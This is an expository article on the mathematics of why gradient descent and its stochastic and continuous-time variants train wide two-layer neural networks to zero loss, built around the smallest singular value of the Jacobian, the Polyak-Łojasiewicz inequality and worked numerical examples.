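# Proving that gradient descent trains wide two-layer networks to zero loss, using the smallest singular value of the Jacobian

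## The network, the loss and the Jacobian

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a set of example inputs match known answers, called labels. The standard training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the total error fastest. A two-layer network has one layer of hidden neurons between input and output, and is the simplest network that is more than a linear model. In 2018 theorists began to prove that gradient descent brings the training error of such a network to zero if the hidden layer is wide enough. One form of the proof relies on the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

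The result needs a proof because the training loss is not convex. A function is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, and on such a function gradient descent cannot get stuck above the minimum. On a network's loss it could, in principle, stall at a point where the slope is zero but the error is still positive. Having many weights may guarantee that some setting of them fits the labels, but not that gradient descent from a random start reaches it. In experiments it usually does. Zhang and co-workers reported in 2016 that training reached zero loss even after they replaced the true labels with random ones. Du, Poczós and colleagues set out to explain why in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018).

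The loss can be non-convex even very close to a solution. Suppose a model has two weights u and v, output uv and a single training label 1, so that its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The loss is zero on the hyperbola uv = 1. The points (½, 2) and (2, ½) both lie on it, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) has output 1.56 and a loss of about 0.16, and a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. Moving the two points closer together makes this rise smaller but does not remove it, so the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) argues that this is typical of models with more weights than training examples, whose solutions form a curved surface. The proof therefore cannot rely on convexity, so it tracks the errors instead of the weights.

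### The setting

There are n training inputs x_1, …, x_n, each a vector of d numbers with length 1, and n labels y_i of order 1. The inputs are the rows of the n by d data matrix X. The network is

f(x) = (a/√m) Σ_j b_j φ(w_j·x),

where the sum runs over m hidden neurons. The number m is the width. Neuron j has a weight vector w_j of d numbers, and φ is the activation, for instance the ReLU, max(0, z), or its smooth relative softplus, log(1 + e^z). Half of the output signs b_j are +1 and half are −1, and they stay fixed. Training changes only the w_j, so there are p = md trainable weights. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in the survey *Deep learning*, use the same form of network, with another normalisation of inputs and starting weights. A running example will help to keep the sizes in view: n = 1,000 samples in d = 100 dimensions, so that a network of width 50 has 5,000 trainable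 weights.

Each w_j starts as a standard Gaussian vector. Since x has length 1, w_j·x is then a standard normal variable, and the sum of m such terms with balanced signs is typically of size about √m. Dividing by √m keeps the output on the order of the output scale a at any width.

Write θ for the list of all p weights, f(θ) for the vector of the n training outputs and r = f(θ) − y for the vector of errors. The loss is ½‖r‖², half the sum of the squared errors. The Jacobian J is the n by p matrix whose entry in row i and column q is the derivative of f(x_i) with respect to weight q. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to weight q is Σ_i r_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_q, which is column q of J multiplied into r. Collecting all p of these derivatives gives

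gradient of the loss = Jᵀr = Jᵀ(f − y),

and gradient descent with step size η is the rule θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηJᵀr_t.

Gradient descent can stop with errors left over if Jᵀ maps some non-zero error vector r to zero, and it reduces errors very slowly when Jᵀ shrinks them almost to zero.

### Singular values

The singular values of a matrix measure this shrinking. A matrix with n rows and at least n columns has n singular values, which are the factors by which its transpose stretches n mutually perpendicular directions. The smallest is the least factor by which the transpose stretches any nonzero vector.

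If the rows of X are the inputs x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.8, 0.6), which have length 1 and are about 37 degrees apart, then Xᵀ sends an error vector (r_1, r_2) to r_1x_1 + r_2x_2. It sends the equal errors (1, 1)/√2 to a vector of length about 1.34, and the opposite errors (1, −1)/√2 to one of length about 0.45, because the inputs are similar and their contributions nearly cancel. These lengths are the two singular values of X. Their squares, 1.8 and 0.2, are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the matrix with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1).

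The same relation holds for any Jacobian: the eigenvalues of the n by n matrix K = JJᵀ are the squares of the singular values of J. If σ is the smallest singular value, then ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ‖r‖ for every error vector, which rearranges to

‖r‖ ≤ ‖gradient‖ / σ.

*Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions* (Xie, Liang and Song, 2016) based its analysis of two-layer ReLU networks on this inequality. Wherever σ is positive, a point with zero gradient has zero error. But the inequality does not imply that the gradient shrinks, or show how fast, and Du and colleagues observed that the 2016 paper did not prove this either.

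### Linear regression, solved in full

For a linear model the missing part is short. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, start from this case. The output is f(x_i) = x_i·θ, with d weights, and the Jacobian is X at every θ. One step of gradient descent changes the errors to

r_{t+1} = Xθ_{t+1} − y = r_t − ηXXᵀr_t = (I − ηXXᵀ)r_t.

Split r_t along the eigenvectors of XXᵀ. A step multiplies the part that belongs to eigenvalue s² by 1 − ηs². If η is at most 1/‖X‖², where ‖X‖ is the largest singular value, then each of these factors lies between 0 and 1 − ησ², and so

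‖r_t‖ ≤ (1 − ησ²)^t ‖r_0‖.

This is geometric convergence, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step. In the example with two inputs, a step size of η = 1/1.8 removes equal errors in one step. But the smallest singular value determines how fast opposite errors shrink, and they keep 89% of their size at each step, so they need about 40 steps to fall by a factor of 100.

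It also limits how far the weights move. Every step is Xᵀ times some vector, so the total movement from θ_0 to the limit is a combination of the inputs. Any two exact solutions differ by a vector v with Xv = 0, which is perpendicular to all the inputs. The total movement is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the limit and any other solution, and by Pythagoras the limit is the solution nearest to θ_0. For example, with the single input (1, 0), the label 1 and the starting point (0, 3), gradient descent ends at (1, 3), because the second weight doesn't affect the error and never moves. In general the movement is −Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹r_0, whose length is at most ‖r_0‖/σ.

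A linear model cannot fit the running example. With 1,000 samples and 100 weights, XXᵀ has 900 zero eigenvalues, and gradient descent never reduces the error along the corresponding eigenvectors.

### What changes for a network

The loss ½‖f − y‖² is convex in the network's outputs f, as in linear regression. The difficulty comes entirely from the map from weights to outputs. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) therefore studied training in the space of functions, where the matrix K = JJᵀ governs how gradient descent changes the outputs. They named this matrix the neural tangent kernel.

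To see K at work, let the step size shrink to zero, which turns gradient descent into gradient flow. The weights then move at the rate −Jᵀr, and the outputs at J times that rate, so

dr/dt = −K r.

This is the law for linear regression with K in place of XXᵀ, except that K depends on the weights and so changes during training. The squared error ‖r‖² falls at the rate 2rᵀKr, which is at least 2λ_min(K)‖r‖², where λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If that eigenvalue stays above some c > 0 throughout training, then ‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ct)‖r(0)‖ and the error goes to zero. For steps of finite size, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi write the corresponding equation as r_{t+1} = (I − ηJ̄_tJ_tᵀ)r_t, where J̄_t is the average of the Jacobian along the segment from θ_t to θ_{t+1}.

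The proof therefore only has to keep the smallest eigenvalue of K away from zero along the path that training takes, not everywhere. In the toy model with output uv, the Jacobian is (v, u) and K is the single number u² + v². K is zero only at the origin, which is also the only place where descent can stall with an error left, and it is at least 2 at every solution. Liu and colleagues generalise this by counting dimensions. The weights at which K has a zero eigenvalue should form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space, which for the toy model (p = 2, n = 1) is a point in the plane. The count makes it plausible that the path avoids this set when p is much larger than n, but it gives no lower bound on the eigenvalue near the path, which is needed to prove a convergence rate.

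If p < n, then Jᵀ maps an n-dimensional space into a lower-dimensional one, so it sends some non-zero vector to zero. The smallest eigenvalue of K is then zero at every θ. A two-layer network therefore needs md ≥ n for this eigenvalue to be positive, which means at least 10 neurons in the running example. With fewer weights, the network may still fit some sets of labels exactly, but for typical labels no exact solution exists.

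The method can also fail at any width because of the data. Suppose that x_i = x_k but y_i ≠ y_k. The two outputs are equal whatever the weights, so the loss never falls below (y_i − y_k)²/4. Rows i and k of the Jacobian are also equal, so Jᵀ maps the error vector with +1 in place i, −1 in place k and 0 elsewhere to zero, which makes σ zero. If the labels agree, zero error may well be possible, but σ is still zero, so the duplicate must be removed before the argument applies. Nearly identical inputs make σ small instead of zero, so the later bounds must depend on how well separated the inputs are.

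### The Jacobian and kernel of a two-layer network

For the network above, the derivative of f(x_i) with respect to the c-th coordinate of w_j is (a/√m) b_j φ'(w_j·x_i) x_ic. Let D_j = diag(φ'(Xw_j)) be the n by n diagonal matrix that holds the slope of neuron j's activation at each of the n inputs. The d columns of J that belong to neuron j then form the block

J_j = (a/√m) b_j D_j X,

and J consists of the m blocks side by side. Since b_j² = 1, the signs drop out of the kernel:

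K = JJᵀ = (a²/m) Σ_j D_j XXᵀ D_j.

Each term has rank at most d, so m terms reach rank n only if md ≥ n, in agreement with the count above.

Written out entry by entry, the sum becomes

K_ik = a² (x_i·x_k) × (1/m) Σ_j φ'(w_j·x_i) φ'(w_j·x_k).

As Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, put it in matrix form, K is an entrywise product. Let ⊙ stand for multiplication entry by entry and let S be the n by m matrix of all the slopes φ'(w_j·x_i). Then

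K = a² (XXᵀ) ⊙ (SSᵀ/m).

The first factor holds the similarity of each pair of inputs. The second holds, for each pair, the product of a neuron's slopes on the two inputs, averaged over all neurons. The ReLU's slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so each entry of the second factor is the fraction of neurons active on both inputs.

The entrywise product lets a network succeed where a linear model struggles. In the earlier example, the inputs were x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose a = 1 and the network has four ReLU neurons with weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). The first neuron is active on both inputs, the second only on x_1, the third only on x_2 and the last on neither. Half of the neurons are active on each input and a quarter are active on both, so K has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5), with eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3. The largest eigenvalue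 is now 2.3 times the smallest, compared with 9 times for linear regression on the same data. Neurons active on only one input let gradient descent change the output for that input without changing the other output. With the largest safe step, opposite errors would shrink by 43% per step instead of 11%, as long as no neuron switches on or off.

### Origins and plan of the proof

Jacot and colleagues showed that as the width goes to infinity, the kernel at initialization tends to a fixed matrix and stays there during training. Du and colleagues gave a proof for finite width later the same year. For ReLU networks, they showed that the least eigenvalue of K stays positive because few neurons switch on or off. In 2018, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi stated a convergence theorem for any model with a squared loss, in terms of the Jacobian's singular values. They applied it to random two-layer networks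 in 2019, with sharper estimates.

Let σ0 be the smallest singular value of J at the random start, r0 = ‖r_0‖ the initial error, and L the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much J changes, in spectral norm, per unit of movement of the weights. In linear regression the weights travel at most r0/σ0. Allow the network's Jacobian to lose up to half of its smallest singular value on the way, and the bound on the distance doubles to 2r0/σ0. Over that distance J changes by at most 2Lr0/σ0. Changing a matrix by some amount in spectral norm lowers its smallest singular value by no more than that amount, so the loss stays within half of σ0 whenever

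4 L r0 ≤ σ0².

Bartlett and colleagues state the condition in this form, with strict inequality. The reasoning looks circular, because the proof that the path is short assumes that the Jacobian's smallest singular value stays bounded away from zero, and the proof of that bound assumes that the path is short. The proof of the convergence theorem has to avoid this circularity.

The proof could track K instead of J, but it would then need a wider network. The change in K can be as large as about 2‖J‖ times the change in J, so keeping λ_min(K) above a fixed fraction of σ0² requires J to change by less than about σ0²/‖J‖, whereas the direct argument allows a change of about σ0. Because L falls like 1/√m, this stricter limit raises the required width by a factor of order (‖J‖/σ0)². Current work still bounds the Jacobian directly for this reason. For example, *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width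 Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (2026) does so for networks trained to satisfy differential equations, which saves a factor in its width condition.

The proof still needs a lower bound on σ0, upper bounds on L and r0, and a check that the inequality holds. For a fixed data set and a smooth activation, σ0 and r0 stabilize as the network gets wider, while L shrinks because each neuron enters the output with the small coefficient a/√m. The inequality therefore holds once m is large enough. The required width depends mostly on σ0, which is the hardest of these quantities to bound because it depends jointly on the data, the activation and the random weights.

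## Proving convergence from the singular value, the Lipschitz constant and the initial error

A proof that gradient descent converges when 4Lr0 ≤ σ0² has to avoid circular reasoning, because the path stays short only if the singular value stays large, which in turn depends on the path staying short. The usual way is to consider the first moment at which the weights could leave a certain ball around the starting point, and to show that this moment never comes. The argument involves no randomness and uses only σ0, L and r0. It works for any model, not just a neural network, whose n outputs f(θ) depend smoothly on its weights, with any labels and from any starting point.

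### Gradient flow

Bartlett and colleagues state the theorem for gradient flow, building on the 2018 result of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. For the loss ½‖f − y‖² it reads as follows. If

L r0 < σ0²/4,

then at every time t > 0

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−σ0²t/2) r0²  and  ‖θ(t) − θ_0‖ ≤ 2r0/σ0.

The loss therefore falls exponentially to zero, and the weights never move further than 2r0/σ0 from where they started. (The full theorem also bounds the distance between the network and its linear approximation.)

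The proof begins with the ball of radius σ0/(2L) around θ_0. Inside it, J differs from its initial value by at most L · σ0/(2L) = σ0/2 in spectral norm, so its smallest singular value is at least σ0/2. This step uses the Lipschitz bound only between θ_0 and points in the ball.

The next step compares how fast the error shrinks with how fast the weights move. The weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖. Since dr/dt = −JJᵀr, the length of the error vector changes at the rate

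d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖.

Inside the ball, ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least (σ0/2)‖r‖. Applying this bound to one of the two factors ‖Jᵀr‖, and keeping the other, gives

d‖r‖/dt ≤ −(σ0/2)‖Jᵀr‖.

The right-hand side is −σ0/2 times the speed of the weights. So if s(t) is the length of the path up to time t, the sum ‖r(t)‖ + (σ0/2)s(t) never increases while the weights are in the ball. The sum starts at r0 and ‖r(t)‖ cannot be negative, so s(t) is at most 2r0/σ0 during that time.

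Suppose the weights reach the edge of the ball, and let T be the first time they do. Up to time T the path has length at most 2r0/σ0, which is less than the ball's radius, σ0/(2L), because L r0 < σ0²/4. A path shorter than the radius cannot reach the edge, so we have a contradiction, and the weights stay in the ball forever. The bound on the distance therefore holds at all times. So does the exponential decay, because d‖r‖²/dt = −2‖Jᵀr‖² ≤ −(σ0²/2)‖r‖² everywhere in the ball.

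The weights θ(t) also converge, because the same argument bounds the length of their path after any time t by 2‖r(t)‖/σ0, which shrinks to zero. At the limit f = y, so the theorem proves that a solution exists near θ_0 instead of assuming it.

For example, if σ0 = 1, L = 0.1 and r0 = 2, then L r0 = 0.2 and the condition holds. The singular value stays above ½ within distance 5 of the start, and the path has length at most 4. The error falls at least as fast as 2e^(−t/4), so it shrinks by a factor of 100 within a time of about 18.4.

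Combining the error and the path length in one sum gives a tighter bound on the path length than the more obvious argument, which inserts the exponential decay of the error into the speed of the weights. If β is an upper bound on ‖J‖ in the ball, the speed is at most βr0e^(−σ0²t/4), and integrating over all time bounds the path length by 4βr0/σ0². This is 2β/σ0 times the bound above, so the condition on r0 would have to be stricter by the same factor.

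### Raising the constant from 1/4 to 1/2

The constant 1/4 comes from treating the singular value as σ0/2 along the whole path, although it starts at σ0 and can fall only gradually. After a path of length s the weights are at most s away from θ_0, so the smallest singular value is at least σ0 − Ls. With s as the variable in place of time,

d‖r‖/ds = −‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖ ≤ −(σ0 − Ls),

and integration gives

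‖r‖ ≤ r0 − σ0s + Ls²/2

for every s up to σ0/L. The right-hand side is a parabola whose lowest value is r0 − σ0²/(2L). If L r0 < σ0²/2, this value is negative and the parabola has already crossed zero at

s* = (σ0 − √(σ0² − 2Lr0))/L.

The error cannot be negative, so the path is no longer than s*. The smallest singular value is at least σ0 − Ls* = √(σ0² − 2Lr0) > 0 along the whole path, so the error satisfies ‖r(t)‖ ≤ r0 e^(−(σ0² − 2Lr0)t).

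The calculation also improves the bounds where the original theorem applies. At that theorem's threshold, L r0 = σ0²/4, the singular value stays at least 71% of its initial value instead of 50%, and the path length is at most 1.17 r0/σ0 instead of 2r0/σ0. For a two-layer network of width m with a smooth activation, L falls like 1/√m, so doubling the constant in the threshold divides the width the proof requires by four.

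The constant cannot rise above 1/2, as a model with one weight and one training example shows. Let f(θ) = θ + θ²/2, starting from θ = 0. The Jacobian is the single number 1 + θ, so σ0 = 1, and it changes by exactly as much as θ does, so L = 1. The output starts at 0, and L r0 is simply the distance from 0 to the target. Gradient flow ends as follows for three targets:

| Target | L r0 | Final weight | Final error | Final singular value |
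|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.225 | 0 | 0.775 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.553 | 0 | 0.447 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The target −0.2 satisfies the condition with 1/4. The target −0.4 violates it, and the weight leaves the ball of radius ½ in which the singular value is at least ½, but the flow still reaches the solution. No weight gives the output −0.6, because f has its minimum of −0.5 at θ = −1. For this target, the flow approaches θ = −1, where the Jacobian vanishes, and an error of 0.1 remains. For the targets −0.2 and −0.4, the path length and the final singular value equal the bounds s* and √(σ0² − 2Lr0). The model f(θ) = σ0θ + Lθ²/2 behaves the same way for any σ0 and L, so whenever Lr0 exceeds σ0²/2, some problem with these values of σ0, L and r0 has no solution.

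At the target −0.5, the flow still converges, but slowly. The error satisfies dr/dt = −2r², which gives r(t) = 1/(2 + 2t). It halves by time 1 but takes until time 99 to fall by a factor of 100. Geometric convergence therefore requires the strict inequality.

The flow can still converge when the condition is violated. In the same model, the target +0.6 also has L r0 = 0.6, but the flow reaches it at θ = 0.483. It would also reach a target of +100, because the Jacobian grows as the weight increases. The condition depends on the size of the initial error but not its direction, so it has to guarantee convergence even in the worst direction.

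### Gradient descent with finite steps

Gradient descent jumps from one point to the next, and the Jacobian can change during the jump. The errors follow the equation from the previous section, in which J_t is the Jacobian at θ_t and J̄_t its average along the segment to θ_{t+1}:

r_{t+1} = (I − ηJ̄_tJ_tᵀ)r_t.

The matrix J̄_tJ_tᵀ need not be symmetric, and its quadratic form need not be positive, so the proof must show that J̄_t and J_t are close.

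Suppose that in the ball of radius 4r0/α around θ_0 all singular values of J lie between α and β, and that L bounds the change of J per unit of distance between any two points of the ball. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent with a step size

η ≤ (1/(2β²)) · min(1, α²/(L r0))

then satisfies

‖r_t‖² ≤ (1 − ηα²/2)^t r0²

and that its total path is at most 4r0/α long.

Each part of the step-size rule has its own purpose. The limit 1/(2β²) prevents overshooting along the directions in which the outputs react most strongly to the weights, as the limit 1/‖X‖² does in linear regression. The factor α²/(L r0) keeps the Jacobian nearly constant during a single step. A step has length η‖J_tᵀr_t‖, which is at most ηβr0, and averaging over the segment halves the change, so J̄_t differs from J_t by at most ηLβr0/2. The rule makes this at most α²/(4β). Because ‖r_t‖ ≤ ‖J_tᵀr_t‖/α, it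 follows that

r_tᵀJ̄_tJ_tᵀr_t ≥ ¾‖J_tᵀr_t‖².

The proof needs only ½ in place of ¾. Expanding the square of r_{t+1} and using ‖J̄_t‖ ≤ β gives

‖r_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖r_t‖² − η(1 − ηβ²)‖J_tᵀr_t‖² ≤ ‖r_t‖² − (η/2)‖J_tᵀr_t‖².

This is the promised geometric decrease, since ‖J_tᵀr_t‖ ≥ α‖r_t‖. Taking square roots, with the inequality √(u² − v) ≤ u − v/(2u), turns it into

‖r_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖r_t‖ − (α/4)‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖.

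So the error plus α/4 times the path length never grows, as in the proof for gradient flow but with a smaller coefficient. It follows by induction that the weights stay in the ball. If the bound holds up to step t, the weights can still move by 4‖r_t‖/α without leaving the ball. The next step has length at most ηβ‖r_t‖ ≤ ‖r_t‖/(2β), which is less than 4‖r_t‖/α, so θ_{t+1} and the segment leading to it also lie in the ball.

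The assumption about α concerns a whole ball, but in practice one can bound the singular value only at the start. In their 2019 paper on two-layer networks, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi gave a version that assumes σ0 ≥ 2α at θ_0 and r0 ≤ α²/(4L). The reason is that over a distance of 4r0/α the Jacobian then changes by at most 4Lr0/α ≤ α, which leaves at least α of the initial 2α. With α = σ0/2 the condition becomes

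L r0 ≤ σ0²/16.

It also makes α²/(L r0) at least 4, so the minimum in the step-size rule is always 1 and any η up to 1/(2β²) is allowed. With η = 1/(2β²), each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − σ0²/(16β²). Reducing the unsquared error by a factor of 100 therefore takes at most about 147(β/σ0)² steps.

This bound is very conservative. In the one-weight model, take the target −0.05, so L r0 = 0.05 is just below 1/16. With α = ½, the ball has radius 0.4, β is 1.4 and the largest permitted step size is 0.255. The theorem guarantees that the error falls by at least 1.6% per step, but the first step actually reduces it by 25% and later steps by about 23%. The theorem's rate uses the lowest singular value the condition permits anywhere in the ball, but the weight here moves by only 0.051.

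Part of the gap between 1/16 and the flow's constant comes from the step size. A more general theorem in the 2018 paper has an adjustable parameter that, with tiny steps, reduces the required radius from 4r0/α to nearly r0/α. Setting α = σ0/2 then brings the condition back to about σ0²/4, but tiny steps make training slow. The paper also has a variant that replaces the Lipschitz condition with the requirement that J change by at most α²/(2β) between any two points of the ball.

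### How far any solution must lie

The bound on the path length would be of little interest if solutions lay much closer to the start than the bound suggests. But Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that they cannot be much closer. If ‖J‖ ≤ β in the region considered, moving the weights by a distance δ changes the outputs by at most βδ. To remove an initial error of r0, the weights must therefore move at least

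r0/β.

Gradient descent moves the parameters by at most 4r0/α, so it ends at a solution at most 4β/α times as far from θ_0 as the nearest one. With small steps, the factor 4 falls to nearly 1. The ratio β/α is the condition number of the Jacobian, and when it is close to 1, gradient descent follows an almost straight path to a solution that is nearly the closest. In linear regression, as shown earlier, it reaches the closest solution exactly.

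Neither r0/β nor r0/α can be improved in general. An example is linear regression started from zero with mutually perpendicular inputs, the shortest of length α and the longest of length β. The nearest solution is at distance r0/α if only the shortest input has a nonzero label, and at distance r0/β if only the longest does. So the distance depends on how the labels line up with the singular directions of the Jacobian, which cannot be determined from σ0, L and r0. For the same reason, a proof that uses only bounds on the singular values has to control the Jacobian over a radius of at least r0/β.

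More training data makes the problem harder in each of these respects. The initial error grows like √n, so the weights must move further, and each row added to the Jacobian can only lower its smallest singular value and raise its largest.

The 2018 paper examines this trade-off between error and distance by training LeNet, a small convolutional network with four layers of weights, on 500 and on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, with 20 runs each. It plots the error, relative to its initial value, against the distance each layer has moved, relative to its initial size. Early in training the plots are straight lines, as expected if each unit of movement removes a fixed amount of error. They stay straight until the error falls to about 20% of its initial value with 500 images, and to about 40% with 5,000. After that, each further reduction takes more movement. When the error reaches 20%, the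 output layer has moved by 25% of its initial size with 500 images and by 50% with 5,000. The match with the theorem is only qualitative, because the paper uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step and which the theorem does not cover.

### Stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training rarely computes the full gradient. The simplest form of stochastic gradient descent picks one training example i at random at each step and changes the weights by −ηr_i∇f(x_i), where r_i is the error on that example. The average of this change over i is 1/n of a full gradient step, so one would expect the error to shrink per step at 1/n of the rate of full gradient descent.

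Showing that the weights stay near the start is harder, because the path is no longer short. Suppose J is constant with n perpendicular rows of length 1, and all n errors are equal. With η = 1, visiting every example once removes the whole error and moves the weights a distance r0 from where they began. The n steps are equally long and mutually perpendicular, so their lengths add up to √n r0. In the running example, the path is over 30 times as long as the displacement, so a proof that bounded the path length would need a much smaller initial error.

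Oymak and Soltanolkotabi therefore bound the distance from θ_0 instead of the length of the path. They look for a quantity, built from the error and the distance, that does not increase on average from one step to the next. By a standard inequality for random processes, the probability that such a quantity ever exceeds C times its initial value is at most 1/C. The error plus a multiple of the distance from θ_0 does not suffice, so they use a function that averages the distances to several points near θ_0.

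Their theorem has a parameter ν ≥ 3. It requires bounds on the Jacobian in a ball of radius νr0/α, and it assumes that no row of J there is longer than B. The step size must satisfy

η ≤ α²/(νβ²B² + νβBLr0).

The weights then stay in the ball with probability at least 1 − (4/ν)(β/α)^(1/p). The expected squared error after t steps, counting only the runs that stay inside, is at most (1 − ηα²/(2n))^t r0².

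With thousands of weights, (β/α)^(1/p) is practically 1, so the probability is about 1 − 4/ν, and a 90% guarantee requires ν = 40. The steps are then at least 20 times smaller than 1/(2β²), the limit for full gradient descent, and smaller still if B is much larger than α. The ball is also ten times as large. The singular value stays above σ0/2 in this ball if L r0 ≤ σ0²/(4ν), which is σ0²/160 for ν = 40. The corresponding bound for gradient descent is σ0²/16.

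Still, the steps are large for such a proof. If α, β and B are of similar size, n stochastic steps reduce the error by an amount comparable to one full gradient step, using about the same amount of computation. The paper contrasts this with proofs that add up the random fluctuations of many steps, which require very small steps to limit the sum.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

The lower bound on the error's decrease always came from one inequality, ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ‖r‖. In terms of the loss ℓ = ½‖r‖², its square is

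‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ 2μℓ, with μ = σ².

This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality for a loss whose minimum is zero. It is named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, who both published work on such inequalities in 1963. Under this inequality, the loss can be large only where the gradient is large, so descent cannot stall at a positive loss. The inequality does not require convexity. In the toy model with output uv, the loss is not convex near any solution, but ‖∇ℓ‖² = 2(u² + v²)ℓ. The inequality therefore holds with μ = 1 at every point at least 1 away from the origin, which includes all points near a solution.

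For networks, too, one can usually hope for a positive μ only in part of the weight space, so a proof must also show that the weights stay in the region where the inequality holds. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove this for any loss with minimum zero. Let H be a Lipschitz constant for the gradient of the loss, and suppose that the PL inequality holds in a ball of radius √(8ℓ(θ_0)/μ) around θ_0. Gradient descent with η ≤ 1/H then stays in the ball, and each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ. The proof uses the fact that such a step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇ℓ‖². Taking the square root of the loss and applying the PL inequality then shows that √ℓ plus √(μ/8) times the path length never grows, which keeps the weights in the ball. No solution can lie closer to θ_0 than √(2ℓ(θ_0)/H).

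Applied to the squared loss, this general theorem gives a better constant than the special one. With μ = σ0²/4 the radius is 4r0/σ0, and the singular value stays above σ0/2 over that distance if

L r0 ≤ σ0²/8,

which is half as strict as σ0²/16. Under this condition H is at most about 1.6β², so steps of 0.6/β² are safe. The constants in the published conditions thus reflect the way each proof proceeds, and their exact values mean little.

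### Chatterjee's criterion

The PL inequality also allows a test that does not mention a Jacobian at all. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, considers any twice continuously differentiable loss ℓ ≥ 0 and defines c(R) as the smallest value of ‖∇ℓ‖²/ℓ in the ball of radius R around θ_0, leaving out points where ℓ is zero. If for some R

4ℓ(θ_0) < R²c(R),

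then gradient flow stays in the ball and converges to a point where the loss is zero, and ℓ falls at least as fast as e^(−c(R)t).

The criterion follows from the same comparison between the speed of the parameters and the rate at which the loss falls. Under gradient flow, √ℓ decreases at the rate ‖∇ℓ‖²/(2√ℓ). Inside the ball, this rate is at least ½√c(R) times the speed ‖∇ℓ‖, so the path has length at most 2√(ℓ(θ_0)/c(R)). The criterion is exactly the condition that this bound is less than R.

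For the squared loss, ‖∇ℓ‖²/ℓ is at least 2(σ0 − LR)² in the ball as long as LR < σ0, so the criterion holds if r0 < R(σ0 − LR). The right-hand side is largest at R = σ0/(2L), which again gives the condition L r0 < σ0²/4, with the same rate of decay. The criterion gives the constant ¼ rather than ½ because it uses the worst ratio in the ball for the whole path. In the one-weight model, the criterion fails at every radius for the target −0.4, even though the flow reaches that target.

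Chatterjee also proves convergence for gradient descent with a step size of at most a constant divided by the product of p, the number of weights, and the largest second derivative of the loss near the start. For a network with 5,000 weights, this bound can be far smaller than 1/(2β²), which does not depend directly on p. The theorem does not cover stochastic gradient descent.

The criterion can hold without a wide network. Chatterjee applies it to networks of any fixed depth and width with smooth, strictly increasing activations that are zero at zero. The training inputs must be linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d. The first-layer weights and all biases start at zero, the weights of the other hidden layers start positive, and the output weights start positive and large. The network's initial output is then zero whatever the output weights are, so increasing them raises the ratio ‖∇ℓ‖²/ℓ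 near the start without changing the initial loss. The criterion holds once they are large enough. Because the weights are positive, contributions from different neurons do not cancel in the gradient. In experiments with two hidden layers of five neurons each, the loss decreased steadily and exponentially over several orders of magnitude with this initialisation, while standard Gaussian weights did not reliably reach zero loss. For Gaussian weights, the proof guarantees success only with a positive probability, which may be very small.

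When n ≤ d, the proof for a two-layer network may not need to keep the weights near their starting point. If the slope of the activation is at least γ > 0 everywhere, each block of the Jacobian satisfies ‖XᵀD_jr‖ ≥ γσ_min(X)‖r‖, and summing over neurons shows that the smallest singular value is at least aγσ_min(X) for all weights. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi used this to prove convergence from any starting point and at any width. With 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, σ_min(X) is zero, so this bound is useless, and Chatterjee's result for networks is useless too. The Jacobian's smallest singular value can then be positive only because different neurons respond differently to the same inputs, and this property can disappear as the weights move.

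### Extensions from 2025

*From Sublinear to Linear* (Aich, Aich and Wade, 2025) applies the same inequality to networks of finite width and any depth, in a region around the start where the tangent kernel K has a known Lipschitz constant. Up to normalisation, the PL constant is the smallest eigenvalue of K at the start minus the most that K can change within the region. If it is positive, gradient descent converges geometrically as long as it stays in the region. The theorem assumes that it stays there, while the trapping argument proves this from σ0, L and r0 and so gives a stronger result where it applies. Working with K instead of J also shortens the distance over which the bound is positive. In the one-weight model, K = (1 + θ)² is positive up to distance 1 from the start, but the bound from its Lipschitz constant is positive only up to 0.37.

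Aich and colleagues also measured these quantities during training. On a two-class version of the handwritten digits task, the smallest eigenvalue of K stayed positive and the loss fell geometrically. In one run with width 1,024 and a step size of 0.001, the weights drifted by 1.870 and left the region. Halving the step size reduced the drift to 0.158 and restored the geometric decrease in the loss. The step size alone can therefore determine whether the weights stay in the region, as the proof assumes, which is why the theorems for gradient descent need an explicit step-size rule.

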